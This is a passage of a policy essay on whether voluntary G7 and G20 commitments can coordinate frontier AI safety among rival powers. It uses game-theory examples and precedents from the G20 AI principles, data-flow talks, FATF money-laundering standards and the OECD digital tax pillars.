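# Can voluntary G7, G20 and similar agreements coordinate frontier AI safety between rival powers?

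## What soft law is and how to tell whether it works

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies build such models, most of them in the United States and China, and the European Union regulates the ones on its market. These three are the chief rival jurisdictions in AI, meaning states or blocs that make or regulate frontier models and compete over them. No treaty that all three have joined requires them to test the models for danger or to tell one another when something goes wrong. They do have many voluntary promises, including the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 agreed in October 2023.

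Promises of this kind are soft law, meaning written commitments by states or companies that no court or treaty body can enforce. Most are also plurilateral, meaning that more than two states, but far fewer than all, agreed to them. Of the many subjects they cover, model evaluation and AI incidents bear most directly on safety. Model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. The exact definition varies between laws, which complicates sharing incident reports across borders.

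### The G7 and the G20

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders meet once a year, and the European Union takes part. The group began at Rambouillet in France in 1975, after the first oil crisis, to discuss economic policy. China has never been a member, and Russia, which joined in 1998, lost its seat in 2014 for annexing Crimea.

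China belongs to the G20 but not the G7. The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and became a leaders' meeting during the 2008 financial crisis. Its members are the European Union, the African Union and 19 countries, including all of the G7, India, Russia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. A G7 text on AI therefore never has China's agreement, whereas a G20 text can, but only if Russia, India and every other member also accept the wording.

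Neither the G7 nor the G20 has a founding treaty or a court. The G7 has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2025). The G20 has no permanent secretariat or staff either. One member holds the presidency for a year, pays for the meetings and sets the priorities, which can change sharply from one year to the next. South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025 focused on disaster risk, debt and climate finance, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G20* (2025). The American presidency in 2026 chose growth and deregulation, trade, energy, and innovation, which included AI.

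The host also controls the guest list, and in 2026 the United States made more use of that power than usual. Its list for the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December leaves out South Africa, a full member, and adds Poland (The Rio Times, *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites*, 2026). It also omits the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the United Nations (Fitzgerald and Massoud, *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*, 2026). The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. Any AI commitment that needs several years of follow-up is vulnerable because the next host may not care about it. In practice such work tends to survive by moving to a body with staff. Often this is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that does much of the technical work for both the G7 and the G20. Sometimes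 the members create a new body, as the G7 did for money-laundering standards.

The main product of a summit is a communiqué, a text that the leaders issue jointly and that takes most of a year to prepare. Ministers and officials first do technical work in separate tracks, which the French Treasury's *France's G7 Presidency in 2026* lists as finance, trade, foreign affairs, development, home affairs, the environment and the digital sector. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, then negotiate a draft. They put disputed wording in square brackets and pass whatever they cannot settle to the leaders, sometimes after working through the last night. Negotiations have often continued until hours before publication (Koch, 2017, *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*).

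Because the text needs every leader's consent, one leader can spoil it. Donald Trump refused to sign the communiqué of the 2018 summit at Charlevoix. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the next summit and avoided a repeat by starting from a blank sheet. Agence Europe's *A final declaration developed in an innovative way* recounts how the leaders wrote a single page themselves. A host can also replace the negotiated text with a summary of the discussion, but that summary commits nobody else. Koch counts five summits in a row, from 2002 to 2006, at which this happened.

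### Why states settle for promises they cannot enforce

Soft law is a slightly odd choice for states. Guzman and Meyer (2010) remark in *International Soft Law* that it would be surprising to see General Motors sign a written agreement with its major suppliers that no court could enforce. Yet states regularly do the equivalent, including on matters they care about a great deal.

Governments use soft law partly because it is faster. Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, argues that governments choose informal agreements to reach a deal quickly and quietly, avoid ratification, and keep the freedom to modify or renounce the deal later. The arms control treaties of the Cold War show how slow formal negotiation can be. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 took more than three. The second Strategic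 Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) took seven, then failed to get through the US Senate. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a rule that took seven years to negotiate would describe systems no longer in use.

The difficulty of ratification is probably a weaker reason for choosing soft law than it looks. A treaty under the US Constitution needs two thirds of the Senate, but Guzman and Meyer point out that a president can also make binding agreements with simple majorities in both houses, or in some cases alone. Authoritarian governments seldom face a legislature that could stop them. If Washington and Beijing have no binding agreement on AI testing, the need for Senate approval can explain only some of the US part in that and none of China's.

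The small penalty for leaving a soft-law agreement better explains why states choose one. Under a treaty, a state that breaks its word loses reputation, and its partner may retaliate. But the partner gains nothing from that lost reputation, and retaliation hurts both of them. Guzman and Meyer infer that states which expect some breaches may sensibly prefer an agreement with smaller penalties, even though it will be breached more often. They also give a second reason, which fits AI rather well. When nobody knows whether a rule will still make sense later, a soft rule lets a state depart from it openly and push the others towards a better one, without reopening a treaty.

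Soft law can also include companies. Only states and international organisations can join a treaty, but a code of conduct can be addressed directly to developers, who can then sign up to it. This makes soft law considerably more attractive for frontier AI, because most of the people who know how to test the models work for the firms that build them.

States that choose an informal agreement over a treaty mainly give up credibility. Lipson writes that treaties exist to stake a nation's reputation on a promise, while the promises in an informal agreement are "less visible and more equivocal". This is a difference of degree, because treaties have no police to enforce them either. But a government that knows it can leave may agree to stricter terms than it would accept in a treaty, and Guzman and Meyer think that soft law will therefore change behaviour more than hard law would in many circumstances.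 Whether this applies to AI depends on how strict the soft-law texts on AI are.

SALT II shows that a soft promise between bitter rivals can hold for a while, even over weapons that each regards as a mortal threat, but can also end easily. After the treaty failed to win ratification, President Reagan, who had campaigned against it, announced in 1982 that the United States would respect its limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Both countries did so voluntarily for several years. Then in late 1986 the United States exceeded the limits by putting one more bomber into service, and justified this as a response to Soviet violations.

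### Two games

Whether a promise needs enforcement depends on what the parties would do without it. *International “Standards” and International Governance* (Abbott, 2000) observes that governments use standards both to coordinate behaviour and to limit it, and that the role of standards varies widely with circumstances. An example with two jurisdictions, A and B, shows the difference between coordinating behaviour and limiting it. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

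Suppose first that A and B each have to pick a format for testing models. If they pick the same one, their laboratories can use each other's results.

| | B picks format 1 | B picks format 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A picks format 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A picks format 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Once both sides have settled on format 1, neither wants to switch, since switching alone would drop it from 3 to 1. The agreement needs no outside enforcement, so a communiqué works as well as a treaty. This remains true if each side prefers its own format. Suppose the side whose format wins gets 4 and the other gets 2, with 1 each for a mismatch. They may argue for months over which format to use, but the side that loses still does better by going along (2) than by refusing (1). Guzman and Meyer give the example of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, a soft agreement through which 27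 maritime authorities inspect ships in the same way.

Now suppose that A and B each have a new model ready, and must choose whether to delay its release until testing is done.

| | B delays | B releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A delays | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by delaying and 4 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 1 by delaying and 2 by releasing early. A therefore does one point better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had delayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A joint statement in favour of delay doesn't change the payoffs, so it doesn't change the outcome of a single round.

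Monitoring alone doesn't help either, because A still prefers a payoff of 4 to 3 even if it can see for certain that B is delaying. Monitoring helps only when its findings have consequences.

For example, a penalty of more than one point for early release makes delay the better choice in both columns. If the other side detects only half of all early releases, the penalty has to exceed two points to have the same effect.

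Repetition is another. Suppose the game goes on indefinitely, and each side delays until the other cheats, then releases early from then on. A cheat gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. If each round counts for a fraction *w* of the one before, the later losses add up to *w*/(1 − *w*), which is more than 1 whenever *w* is above one half. So rivals can sustain delay without a court if they care enough about the future. Monitoring also matters, because if the other side takes one extra round to notice, the cheat collects the extra point twice, and *w* has to be above about 0.71. Lipson similarly argues that a state that sharply discounts the future does best to exploit its good reputation for short-term gain. A government that believes the next model will decide the whole contest is in that position, because it sees no later rounds worth protecting.

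The payoffs are open to dispute. If releasing an untested model is dangerous enough to the country that releases it, the 4 might be 2.5. Each side would then want to delay if it expected the other to, and reassurance would be enough. Much of the disagreement over what soft law can do for AI safety is about which of these tables governments think they are in, and they may not know. Guzman and Meyer note that states unsure of this may want a treaty, in case what looks like coordination turns out to be a prisoner's dilemma.

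### Five stages

How far a promise has progressed on a five-stage scale is a better measure of whether soft law works than the number of texts summits produce, although texts are easy to count.

1. Text agreed. The parties have accepted the same written words. A host's summary falls short of this.
2. Conduct reported. Companies or states publish what they do to keep the promise, usually in their own words and without an outside check.
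3. Conduct changed. Somebody does something that they would not have done without the promise.
4. Duty written into law somewhere. At least one jurisdiction has turned the promise into an obligation with a penalty behind it.
5. Compatible practice in rival jurisdictions. What developers and authorities do in the United States, China and the European Union is similar enough that one side can use another's test results or incident reports. Identical laws are unnecessary, and in principle so are laws.

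Stage 3 is the hardest to establish. Lipson warns against treating every shared expectation as cooperation, since each party may only be doing what suits it. If a company tested its models before a summit and still tests them afterwards, the testing is not evidence that the summit had any effect. Likewise, at stage 4, a legislature may have its own reasons for passing a law that resembles a G7 text. The stages can also occur out of order, with a law passed before anyone has reported anything.

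Stage 4 in one large jurisdiction can largely bring about stage 5 for test formats, but not for delay. If A writes format 1 into law, B knows what A will do for years to come, and B's best reply is to use format 1 as well. But if A's law forces its developers to wait for testing, B gets a payoff of 3 by waiting too and 4 by releasing early. B therefore has no reason to stop releasing early, and the law raises B's payoff from 2 to 4 while leaving A with 1. A can soften this by applying its law to every firm that sells in its market, including B's firms. That penalizes early release only for firms that want A's customers, and it doesn't constrain B's government.

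Rivals may also write laws that conflict. Shaffer and Pollack show in *Hard v. Soft Law* that hard and soft instruments often work against each other, whereas most earlier scholars had treated them as alternatives or complements. A state that dislikes a rule others have made binding can promote a softer text in a friendlier forum and cite that instead, and there are many AI forums to choose from.

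## The G20 AI Principles of 2019 and the promise of free data flows

In June 2019 Japan, then holding the G20 presidency, launched two digital commitments within three weeks. One was a set of AI principles, and the other was "data free flow with trust", a plan to let data cross borders with few restrictions. The United States, China and the European Union endorsed both. European law has since adopted a definition from the document on which the AI principles were based, but the data plan has not yet produced a rule on data flows.

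### What the G20 accepted

The AI principles came from the OECD. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities prepared them over four meetings, and ministers adopted them on 22 May 2019 as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. OECD recommendations are not binding, but they can influence later laws. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, notes that many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia rest on guidelines that the OECD first adopted in 1980. The OECD's 36 members and six other states signed up at once, according to CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*, but China and Russia did not.

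The G20's trade and digital ministers met at Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached the AI principles to their statement as an annex (G20, 2019). The G20 leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka at the end of the month.

The first of the annex's two sections contains five principles, mainly for those who build and use AI: inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The safety principle is the most relevant to frontier models. Under it, AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse. Developers and operators should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that others can analyse what a system did, and should manage risk throughout its life. The annex doesn't specify how to test whether a risk is unreasonable, who would judge the result, or what would happen if a system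 failed.

The second section contains five recommendations to governments, such as funding research and developing common technical standards. G20 members "support" the first section, which covers other people's conduct, but only "take note" of the second, which covers their own. The ministers also described the whole annex as non-binding. China accepted a sentence saying that AI developers should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", which suggests that no government expected the wording to constrain it.

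The OECD revised its own AI principles in 2024, adding, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm. The G20's 2019 annex has no such clause.

### How a definition became law

The most successful part of the OECD's text was its definition of an AI system, which is not itself one of the principles. The 2019 version covered machine-based systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", which poorly described models that learn their behaviour from data. In November 2023 the OECD replaced it with a definition under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and its objectives may be explicit or implicit. The new definition lists "content" among the possible outputs, which made clear that it covers generative AI.

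The same ten-word phrase about inferring outputs from inputs appears in Article 3 of the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, and in Article 2 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. Both definitions differ slightly from the OECD's. The Act adds that a system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD puts in a separate sentence. The convention covers outputs that "may influence" physical or virtual environments, where the OECD uses "can influence".

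Similar wording doesn't prove influence, but there is better evidence in the EU's case. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, from 2021, defined AI as software built with any of the techniques on an attached list. The final Act dropped the list because, according to its preamble, the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations". So a soft-law text changed what a legislature wrote. The influence also ran the other way to some extent. The OECD was revising its definition while the EU was negotiating the Act, and it says it changed "real" environments to "physical" ones partly to align with other international processes. Many of the same governments took part in all three negotiations.

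The part that became binding law was also quite narrow. A definition determines which systems a law covers, but a legislature must still add the duties. The EU wrote those duties itself, and its obligations for frontier models depend on a separate definition, "general-purpose AI model", which the OECD's recommendation doesn't contain.

The US National AI Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021, defines AI in nearly the same words as the OECD's 2019 text. The act coordinates federal research but puts no safety duties on developers. The United States had also supported the OECD principles from the start. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, called the recommendation "a historic step", Project DISCO reported. Even the borrowed definition may therefore reflect a view that Washington already held.

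It is hard to identify anything the principles caused in China. A Chinese government expert committee published eight principles for AI on 17 June 2019, including fairness, privacy, safety and shared responsibility. This was only eight days after the Tsukuba meeting, too soon for the G20 text to have prompted them, though the drafters could well have been reading the OECD's work. China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and chatbots followed in 2022 and 2023 and grew mostly out of its older controls on online content. On the five-stage scale, the principles reached the stage of agreement on a text in all three rival jurisdictions. The definition went further, but mainly among states that already worked together in the OECD.

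### Data free flow with trust

Shinzo Abe, Japan's prime minister, first proposed "data free flow with trust" at Davos in January 2019, as Digital Watch's *The G20 Osaka Data Track raises controversy* recounts. He wanted international rules that would let data move freely between countries that protected privacy, intellectual property and security. At the Osaka summit he sat between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to launch the "Osaka Track", a process for negotiating such rules, and 24 governments signed, as The Japan Times (2019) reported. G20 members India, Indonesia and South Africa did not sign.

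The signatories promised much less than the slogan suggested. The declaration, which Brazil's foreign ministry published in full, doesn't contain the words "free flow". It committed them to "seek to achieve a high standard agreement" on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where 78 members had joined talks that January. China could sign this without giving anything up. Palit (2019) notes that Beijing wanted further discussion before the trade talks covered data flows and storage, a position close to that of the three countries that didn't sign.

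The separate declaration that the G20 (2019) leaders issued at Osaka does contain the phrase "data free flow with trust", but alongside a statement that "legal frameworks, both domestic and international, should be respected". A government that restricts data exports by law can cite that statement in its defence. Indonesia joined the declaration, although according to The Jakarta Post (2019) it had stayed out of the Osaka Track over data protection. During the drafting, China sided with India and South Africa against Japan and Australia, and a participant told Third World Network that the final wording met their core concerns.

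Meanwhile, governments were adding data localisation measures, which are rules that keep data inside a country. The number rose from 67 in 35 countries in 2017 to 144 in 62 countries in 2021, according to a count cited by the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy research network. The Osaka summit fell between those years, so the figures can't isolate its effect, but they show that signing was a poor predictor of what governments did. The four most restrictive countries were China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, two of which had signed at Osaka and two of which had refused.

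The rule on free data flows then lost its main sponsor, the United States. In 2019 the Trump administration had proposed that the WTO agreement guarantee free data flows, ban localisation requirements and stop governments from demanding to see software source code. The Biden administration withdrew all three proposals in October 2023 to give Congress room to regulate large technology firms, as Lawder (2023) reported in *US drops digital trade demands at WTO*. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) said that many countries were rethinking their approach to data and source code, and that it wanted "enough policy space" for those debates. The source-code proposal matters for AI because a regulator that wants to inspect a model may need to see its code, although trade agreements often make exceptions for specific investigations. Within days, American and other G7 trade ministers jointly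 endorsed free data flows again, as CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* noted, but the endorsement had no negotiating text attached and did not commit them to anything.

The G7 continued to pursue a narrower version of Abe's idea. In 2023, again under a Japanese presidency, it agreed on a standing arrangement at the OECD, in which a community of experts does the work. The experts can compare national data rules and suggest practical fixes, but they can't require a government to let data leave the country.

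The WTO talks eventually produced an agreement. At a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, 66 members announced that they would apply it among themselves for the time being. It covers electronic signatures and invoices and bars customs duties on electronic transmissions. ITIF's *WTO's MC14 Let the E-Commerce Moratorium Expire* (2026) notes that the agreement lacks a rule on free data flows, a ban on localisation and protection for source code. ITIF, a Washington think tank, wanted all three.

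The United States pushed for the talks in 2017 but stayed out of the agreement, which includes China. Kanth reports that Washington objected to the exceptions for security and personal data, among other things. The group has since grown to 67 participants, but it still lacks the consent of the whole WTO, which it needs to make the agreement part of WTO rules. In July 2026 the United States and Brazil questioned the agreement's status at the WTO, alongside India and Pakistan, as the Trade β Blog (2026) reported. Some participants are still deciding whether to ratify. Switzerland's public consultation runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

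### Why the definition spread and the data rule did not

Agreeing on a shared definition is close to a pure coordination problem. The EU gains from using the OECD's wording because companies and foreign regulators already know it, and it gives up very little because it can still attach whatever duties and exemptions it likes. The EU benefits from a clearer law even if nobody else adopts the definition, and each new adopter makes the wording a bit more useful to the next.

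A rule on data flows takes away a power that governments want to keep. They restrict data exports to protect privacy, to give their police and security services access, to help local firms, or to keep regulatory options open. The result is a prisoner's dilemma only if both sides would rather have open flows everywhere than restrictions everywhere. A government that ranks control over its data above the gains from trade would rather everyone kept control, so there is no outcome both sides prefer that a treaty could help them reach.

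The American reversal fits this reading better than it fits cheating. Washington openly announced that it wanted to keep the freedom to regulate, which is roughly what India and China had been arguing for all along. Because the change was open, better monitoring would not have prevented it.

This contrast can be overstated. The definition spread easily because the governments adopting it had similar legal systems. A definition that required equally little of governments might fare worse between the United States and China if it determined whose companies faced a burdensome law. A single commitment can also involve both kinds of problem. For example, two governments might readily agree on what counts as an AI incident but still refuse to share the records of one.

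### How well members keep their promises

The University of Toronto has the longest-running measurements of whether members keep their summit promises. Its G7 Research Group, a volunteer network of scholars and students, has published yearly scores since 1996, and a sister group covers the G20. The researchers pick a sample of each summit's commitments and look for public evidence of what each member did afterwards. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. The researchers then convert the average score, *S*, into a percentage, 50 × (*S* + 1).

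In 2025 the G7 promised, among other things, to sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI. Six of the eight members, counting the EU, scored +1 for keeping the promise, while Japan and the United States scored 0 for partly keeping it. The average is +0.75, which converts to 88%. These percentages make compliance look somewhat better than it is, because a government that has only made a start on every promise scores 50%. An average of 80% can mean that members fully kept 60% of their promises and partly kept the rest.

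The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the latest G7 scores, and the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives the latest G20 scores. The figure for the G7's AI promises comes from *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025).

| Promises | Number scored | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G7 summit of 2025, all subjects | 20 of 148 | 80% |
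| G7 summit of 2025, digital | 6 | 91% |
| G7 summits since 2018, AI | 4 | 92% |
| G20 summit of 2024, all subjects | 13 of 174 | 70% |
| G20 summit of 2024, digital | 1 | 79% |

(The 91% is the average of the six digital scores that van Nieuwstadt and Goheen report.)

Overall G7 compliance was 96% for the 2023 summit and 92% for the 2024 summit, and has fallen since. The EU led the latest round with 95%, while the United States got 73% and Japan came last with 65%. In the G20, China scored 77% and the United States 27%, the lowest of any member. Joe Biden made the American G20 promises in November 2024, two months before Donald Trump took office, so the American score largely measures how Trump treated them.

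Kirton, who directs the G20 group, concludes from the 92% score for AI that G7 governments keep their leaders' promises. I don't think the score supports that conclusion, because it rests on only four of the 57 promises he counts between 2018 and 2024. One of the four, from the 2019 Biarritz summit, was to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". It scored 100%, but it is hard to see how a government could have failed to keep it. A promise from Charlevoix in 2018 to promote retraining programmes, which cost money, scored 75%.

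The same pattern appears outside AI. The worst result for 2025, at 31%, was for a promise to write a roadmap for trade in critical minerals with minimum criteria, and it is easy to check at the end of the year whether that roadmap exists. The choice of sample may add to the problem, because Wu and Kaur list the "ability to comply to some degree within a year" among the criteria for choosing commitments, which tends to leave out slow and difficult ones.

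The scores also don't show that a promise caused anything, because the analysts record what governments did after the summit and don't estimate what they would have done without it. All eight G7 members got full marks for promoting investment in quantum technology, which they had commercial and military reasons to do anyway. On the G20's one digital promise for 2024, about the transparency and responsibility of online platforms, China got +1 and the United States 0. The promise was to act "in line with relevant policies and applicable legal frameworks", so each government could meet it under its own rules, and a high score is not evidence that those rules are compatible. High compliance here is weak evidence of changed conduct, the third stage of the scale, and no evidence of the fifth stage.

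The scores are even less informative about frontier safety, because the two AI promises in the 2025 sample were about helping small firms and using AI in energy systems. That partly reflects a change in what the G7 promises. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments at Charlevoix dealt with risks, compared with eight of the 47 in the leaders' AI statement of 2025.

### G20 texts on AI after 2019

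Later G20 presidencies have mostly reaffirmed the principles. Under Saudi Arabia in 2020, the digital ministers went slightly further than they had at Tsukuba. They supported both sections of the annex, and each member committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", according to the text Eye of Riyadh reproduced. They also attached examples of national policies, an early and very loose form of reporting in which governments supplied their own evidence.

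The G20's AI discussions then shifted towards development, as one would expect while India, Brazil and South Africa held the presidency from 2023 to 2025. At their meeting in Maceió, Brazil, the digital ministers chose sustainable development and reducing inequality as their AI theme (G20, 2024). The equivalent meeting in Cape Town a year later ended with only a chair's statement (G20, *Digital Economy Working Group*, 2025).

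The leaders' declaration from the Johannesburg summit of November 2025 reaffirmed the 2019 AI principles and recalled what the leaders had agreed in New Delhi and Rio, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*. In *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, Kirton (2025) counts five commitments on AI among the declaration's 195 and calls most of them unambitious and focused on Africa. Kirton also recounts that the United States had no part in these commitments because Trump's government boycotted the summit.

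## Two precedents: money-laundering standards and the digital tax deal

AI is a fairly new subject for the G7, so its older projects better show what it takes for an unenforceable agreement to become binding. The G7's standards against money laundering are now part of national law almost everywhere. Only one of the two parts of a later G7 and G20 deal on taxing the digital economy came into force. It became law in dozens of countries, though American companies later won an exemption.

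### From a recommendation to a bank's refusal

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the money-laundering standards. According to the FATF, the G7 leaders and the president of the European Commission created it in July 1989 because the drug trade alarmed them, and they invited eight other countries to join. Switzerland and Luxembourg, both known for banking secrecy, were two of them. In 1990 it published 40 recommendations, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force*. The recommendations are soft law, which means they are not legally binding as a treaty would be.

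The money-laundering recommendations take effect through national law. For instance, two of them are that banks should identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Neither matters much to a bank until a legislature makes it a legal duty and attaches a fine. The European Community passed its first money-laundering directive in 1991, only a year after the recommendations appeared.

Other members then check the result. A team of officials from several countries reads the laws, visits for about two weeks, and interviews regulators, police and banks. It grades both the laws and how well they work, and the FATF publishes the report. A new round of reviews has begun, and the reports adopted by June 2026 included those on two G7 members, Italy (FATF (2026), February meeting) and Canada (FATF (2026), June meeting). Nine regional bodies do the same work for countries outside the FATF,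 which brings the total to more than 200 jurisdictions.

A country with a bad review usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF can put it on the public "grey list". The country then commits to fix its weaknesses by agreed dates (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). In June 2026 the list had 22 jurisdictions, including Monaco and Bulgaria, which is an EU member. The FATF puts countries that won't cooperate on a separate blacklist and asks its members to take countermeasures against them.

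Grey-listing is costly because of how banks respond to it, though it restricts no transactions itself. A bank in New York that moves dollars for banks in a grey-listed country has to check those payments more carefully, and its regulator may fine it if it misses something. So it raises its charges or stops serving those banks. Investors may also use the list as a quick guide to risk.

Retaliation between governments hurts both sides, but a bank will drop a risky customer to protect its own business, even if no G7 government has asked it to.

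### How much grey-listing costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Kida and Paetzold (2021), provides the best-known estimate. It uses quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Countries on the list tend to have other problems that deter investors, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the list's effect.

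To deal with this, they used lasso, a form of regression that discards variables that add little to the fit. They started with 2,842 candidate variables, built from data such as interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings. They ran lasso once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of grey-listing with an ordinary regression that controlled for both sets.

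They found that inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval: 4.6% to 10.5%). Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3% to 4% of quarterly GDP. An economy that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, would receive about $1.9 billion less in each quarter around the listing.

The estimate is less solid than the narrow interval suggests. Only 28 of the 81 countries with complete data had ever been on the list, and grey-listing accounted for about 0.7% of the observations. When Kida and Paetzold changed the number of quarters they counted as "around the listing", the estimated effect ranged from 4.8% to 8.2%. Several earlier studies they reviewed found small effects or none.

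In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) of the Inter-American Development Bank estimate a much smaller fall in inflows, 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or roughly $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same imaginary economy. Their estimate is lower partly because they try to separate the effect of the listing itself from adjustments that banks make while a review is still under way. It is probably the safer figure for the effect of the list alone. A loss of that size is still serious for a poor country, and countries recovered only 40% to 70% of it after leaving the list.

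### China, Russia and compliance on paper

The FATF has influenced countries well beyond the G7's allies. Russia was on its first public list of uncooperative countries in 2000. It then passed a money-laundering law, came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. China joined in 2007 and later let a team led by the IMF review its anti-money-laundering system, and the FATF published the review in 2019. Banks need foreign banks to trust them in order to move dollars and euros, which gave both governments a strong reason to accept rules written by others.

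The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine. Suspension didn't release Russia from the standards, and Russia kept its seat in the regional body for Eurasia. Ukraine has asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, but members decide by consensus and some are friendly to Russia. Russia isn't on the June 2026 grey list either.

Another limit is that the pressure works best on countries that depend on the financial system more than it depends on them. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the fall in inflows is concentrated in emerging economies and those most open to trade and capital. The United States is less exposed because foreign banks will not stop dealing in dollars over its failures to comply. The FATF's 2016 review gave it the lowest possible grade for identifying companies' real owners, yet it never went on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 that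 required companies to disclose their owners, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted all domestic companies from it.

Critics often say that countries under this pressure comply only on paper. For example, a government can copy a model law and set up an investigations unit that opens no cases. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, in 2025 work discussed by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while damaging their economies.

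The FATF responds that it grades results as well as laws, and the round that began in late 2025 puts more weight on results. This is a reasonable response, because a government can't answer questions about its prosecutions just by pointing to a statute. But better grading doesn't show that criminals launder less money, and Lagarda and Verastegui say their findings don't address that either. The evidence does support the conclusion that the standards changed laws and how banks treat customers, in China as well as in the West. That is stage 4 and a good part of stage 5 on the five-stage scale, further than any G20 text on AI has come.

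### Pillar One and the missing American signature

The digital tax deal began with a complaint about old rules, under which a country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or factory. A search engine or app store can earn a great deal from people in a country where it has neither. France and several other countries responded with digital services taxes, levies on revenue that fall mainly on American firms, and the United States threatened tariffs in return.

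G7 finance ministers reached a compromise in June 2021. In October, more than 135 members of the Inclusive Framework, a wider group that the OECD runs with the G20, agreed to a political statement with two parts, or "pillars" (OECD). The United States and China both joined the statement.

Pillar One would move some taxing rights to the countries where customers are. It would cover companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. If a company had revenue of €100 billion and profit of €30 billion, the first €10 billion of profit (10% of revenue) would stay under the old rules. The customers' countries could tax a quarter of the remaining €20 billion, or €5 billion, divided in proportion to sales. A country with 8% of the sales could therefore tax €400 million of profit, even if the company had no office there. In exchange, governments would drop their digital services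 taxes.

Existing tax treaties forbid this kind of taxation, so governments needed a new convention to bring in Pillar One and couldn't rely on national laws alone. At least 30 jurisdictions have to ratify it (Regfollower). They also have to be home to enough of the affected companies, which means holding 600 of the 999 points assigned under the convention. The United States holds 486, leaving 513 for everyone else, so the convention can't take effect without US ratification.

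The talks stopped just short of a final text. According to an OECD (2025) report to G20 finance ministers, negotiators put a revised convention to the members in June 2024, and only one objected. That member said it objected because the members had not yet settled a companion scheme for pricing routine marketing and distribution work, and because another member had accepted the text while reserving its position on whether to sign. The OECD named neither country. The second reason is easy to understand, since it makes little sense to give up a digital services tax for a convention that may never take effect.

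Donald Trump then declared on his first day back in office, in January 2025, that the global tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress acted. In May 2026 the G7 finance ministers asked for an OECD report by the end of the year that would identify "a shared understanding of any challenges" from the digital economy (G7, 2026). Governments thought they had roughly such an understanding in 2021, so the talks are nearly back where they began. Members of the Inclusive Framework have now asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

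### Pillar Two and the American exemption

Pillar Two sets a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, calculated country by country. It doesn't require a treaty. Governments don't have to adopt it, but those that do must follow common rules.

The design makes adoption attractive to a country once enough others have adopted it. Suppose a group's subsidiary earns €100 million in a tax haven and pays 5% tax there. Leaving aside some deductions, the group owes another €10 million to reach the 15% minimum. The haven can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under a backstop, the "undertaxed profits rule". The group pays €15 million in every case, so keeping the rate at 5% doesn't help the haven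 attract companies, and the €10 million goes to foreign treasuries.

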